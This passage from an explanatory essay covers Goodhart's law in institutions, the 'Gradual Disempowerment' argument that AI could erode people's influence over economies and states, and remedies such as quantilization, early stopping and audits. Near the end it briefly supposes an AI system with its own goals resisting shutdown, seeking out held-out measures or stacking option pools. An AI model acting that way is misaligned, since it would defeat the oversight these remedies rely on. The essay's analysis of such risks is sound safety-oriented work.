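John and colleagues argue that proxies diverge less from the goals they stand for when the institutions that set them also face selection. If a firm rewards its staff for the wrong thing, its profits may fall, and it must then change the reward or risk bankruptcy. They contrast this with an apocryphal story about a Soviet nail factory, whose customers, unlike those in a market, could not buy their nails elsewhere. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, it made millions of flimsy ones, and when they switched to weight, it made a single enormous nail.

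This kind of selection can work even if nobody knows which measure went wrong, and it doesn't matter whether a person or a program found the bad option. But competition punishes a firm only for failures that cost it money. Environmental damage often costs it nothing, though as John and colleagues note, a tax on carbon emissions could change that. Competition also works only if customers have a better alternative. Before 2008, investors could choose among several rating agencies, but the agencies had made similar mistakes.

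Competition can also be slow. The American bank Wells Fargo rewarded employees so strongly for selling additional products that some opened accounts without customers' knowledge, and competition did not prevent it. John and colleagues suggest that some failures persist inside companies because markets have not yet had time to correct them. AI could make this delay matter more. If a company changes its product every day while its customers renew once a year, it could make hundreds of harmful changes before it loses a customer.

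Elections have similar limits. John and colleagues treat votes as a proxy for good government and point out that politicians can buy votes or win them with insincere promises, but they know of no research that explicitly studies elections this way. Voters also have to judge a government as a whole, so a misleading hospital target may not affect the result.

### What if institutions no longer need people?

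*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken several of these limits at once. According to the paper, economies and states serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people's labour, taxes and cooperation. That dependence gives institutions a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. About 60 percent of US GDP pays for labour. If AI replaced most of that labour, people would lose income they could use to influence companies, and states would have less reason to look after them.

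Suppose a government raises 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages and the rest from taxes on company profits. If poor health lowers wages by 10 percent, the government loses 8 percent of its revenue. If only 20 percent came from wages, it would lose 2 percent. Revenue would then be a much weaker indicator of how citizens are doing, even if the government had not tried any harder to raise it.

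Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, as a precedent. Their governments can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. The comparison has limits because a state's existing institutions also matter. Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, culture and the state would keep each other in check. Companies can use wealth from AI to lobby against regulation. If the state instead taxes and distributes that wealth, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. The state may also need fewer soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders.

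Most of this argument holds if AI is only a tool. Kulveit and colleagues write that institutions could drift away from human interests even while each AI system does what its users specified. Their more extreme scenarios, in which AI systems command resources or develop a culture of their own, require AI to be more than a tool. The researchers don't estimate how much human work AI would have to replace before the checks weaken, but they propose indicators that would help show whether the process had begun, such as AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

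In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) replies that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. Disruptive technology has often provoked organized resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks that workers threatened by AI may be better placed to organize than earlier ones, because many are highly skilled. He also expects different outcomes in the United States, Europe and China, since their institutions differ.

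Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about collective action, though they do consider counterforces such as regulation and explain why these might fail. His examples show that people resist, but not that they succeed. He acknowledges that the early revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. A strike also hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need.

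Timing is therefore crucial. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect AI to do, so serious conflict could start before AI has replaced most of their work, while they still have bargaining power. But even successful resistance might not change a bad proxy. For example, a union could win protection against layoffs while the company keeps maximizing clicks.

### Remedies for each form

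An institution can also limit its own optimization. Different remedies suit different forms of Goodhart's law:

| Remedy | Form it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out measure | Regressional | Paying for data that nobody may use to choose |
| Stopping early | Extremal | Losing gains that further search would have brought |
| Random choice among good options | Extremal | Lower scores and decisions that are hard to justify |
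| Causal test | Causal | Time, and a direct measure of the goal |
| Secrecy and random audits | Adversarial | Less trust and slower feedback |

A held-out measure is one that the institution never uses to choose or reward anything. Netflix's results from the users it left out when picking winners are an example. The measure's errors must differ from the proxy's, and those of OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update probably did not.

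Neth calls his version of early stopping "chill optimization". The institution raises the proxy until the goal starts to get worse, then stops and looks for a better proxy. It doesn't need to measure the goal exactly, but it does need to know whether the goal is rising or falling, which can be difficult. A hospital that adjusts its rota every month but reviews patients' health once a year could pass the best point in February and not find out until December. Even then, the decline in health might be due to a flu epidemic rather than the rota.

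*Quantilization*, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, means choosing at random among high-scoring options. Suppose a program produces a million rotas much like those managers usually write, and the ten with the highest scores would be disastrous. Choosing the top scorer guarantees a disaster, while choosing at random from the top 1 percent, or 10,000 rotas, leads to one only once in a thousand times. In general, choosing from the top 1 percent makes any option at most 100 times as likely as choosing at random from the whole pool would, so disasters that are rare enough in the pool remain unlikely.

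If the extremes aren't dangerous, choosing from the top 1 percent of options instead of taking the best one gives up value. In the circle example, where they are dangerous, options in the top 1 percent have an average goal value of about 1.4, compared with about 0.6 for the best of a million. In the model with normally distributed noise, where a stronger search always helps, they average only 1.88, compared with 3.44 for the best. The protection also depends on where the options come from. If developers have trained the program to write high-scoring rotas, as Meta did with its advertising model, disastrous rotas may no longer be rare in the pool.

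A causal test raises the proxy in some randomly chosen cases and checks whether the goal improves. In Manheim's example, a school measures attendance, and the additional pupils who come sleep through class or disrupt it. The school could reward attendance in half its classes and compare what pupils learn, but it would need a test of learning that teachers had no reason to coach for. A small trial can also miss effects that appear only at scale, such as many windmills changing the wind.

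Secrecy makes gaming harder because people don't know what to exploit. According to Manheim, secrecy works only if they understand the goal well enough to pursue it without seeing the measure, and it wears off as they notice what earns rewards. A ministry could instead name four subjects and draw one at random after the exams to decide schools' rewards. Coaching pupils in a single subject would then help a school only a quarter of the time, but a good school could lose its reward through bad luck. Manheim notes that public authorities have a greater duty to be fair than private firms, which makes such methods harder for them to use.

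Random audits let an institution keep its rules public. Suppose an unsupported diagnosis brings a Medicare Advantage insurer $3,400, and auditors check 5 percent of diagnoses. If insurers must repay the money and pay a fine when caught, the fine has to be about $65,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If auditors check 20 percent, $13,600 is enough. Large fines would also punish honest mistakes, so checking more often is better. AI could help, because software that lets insurers search medical charts cheaply could also let auditors check them cheaply.

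None of these remedies requires an AI system to have good goals, or any goals. The first four limit or test what an institution does with its scores, so they would work equally well if a committee had done the search. Secrecy and audits act on the people and firms being measured. Some of the remedies would be less reliable if an AI system had its own goals. Neth points out that early stopping assumes the system lets people switch it off. Such a system might also try to discover the held-out measure or fill the pool with options it preferred.

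Institutions can also look for problems before they adopt a measure. Manheim recommends *pre-gaming*, in which the designers imagine how people might exploit the measure. An AI tool could help by searching for the options that score highest on it, and people could then inspect those options without putting any into practice. This would reveal only the failures that the inspectors recognized.

If a measure still looks too easy to exploit, Manheim suggests using it for information instead of rewards. A company could use performance scores to pair struggling employees with mentors rather than to set bonuses. The company would lose whatever extra effort the bonuses had produced, and a later manager might bring the bonuses back. In England, a phonics test that was useful for finding children at risk of reading difficulties soon became a way to grade their teachers and schools.
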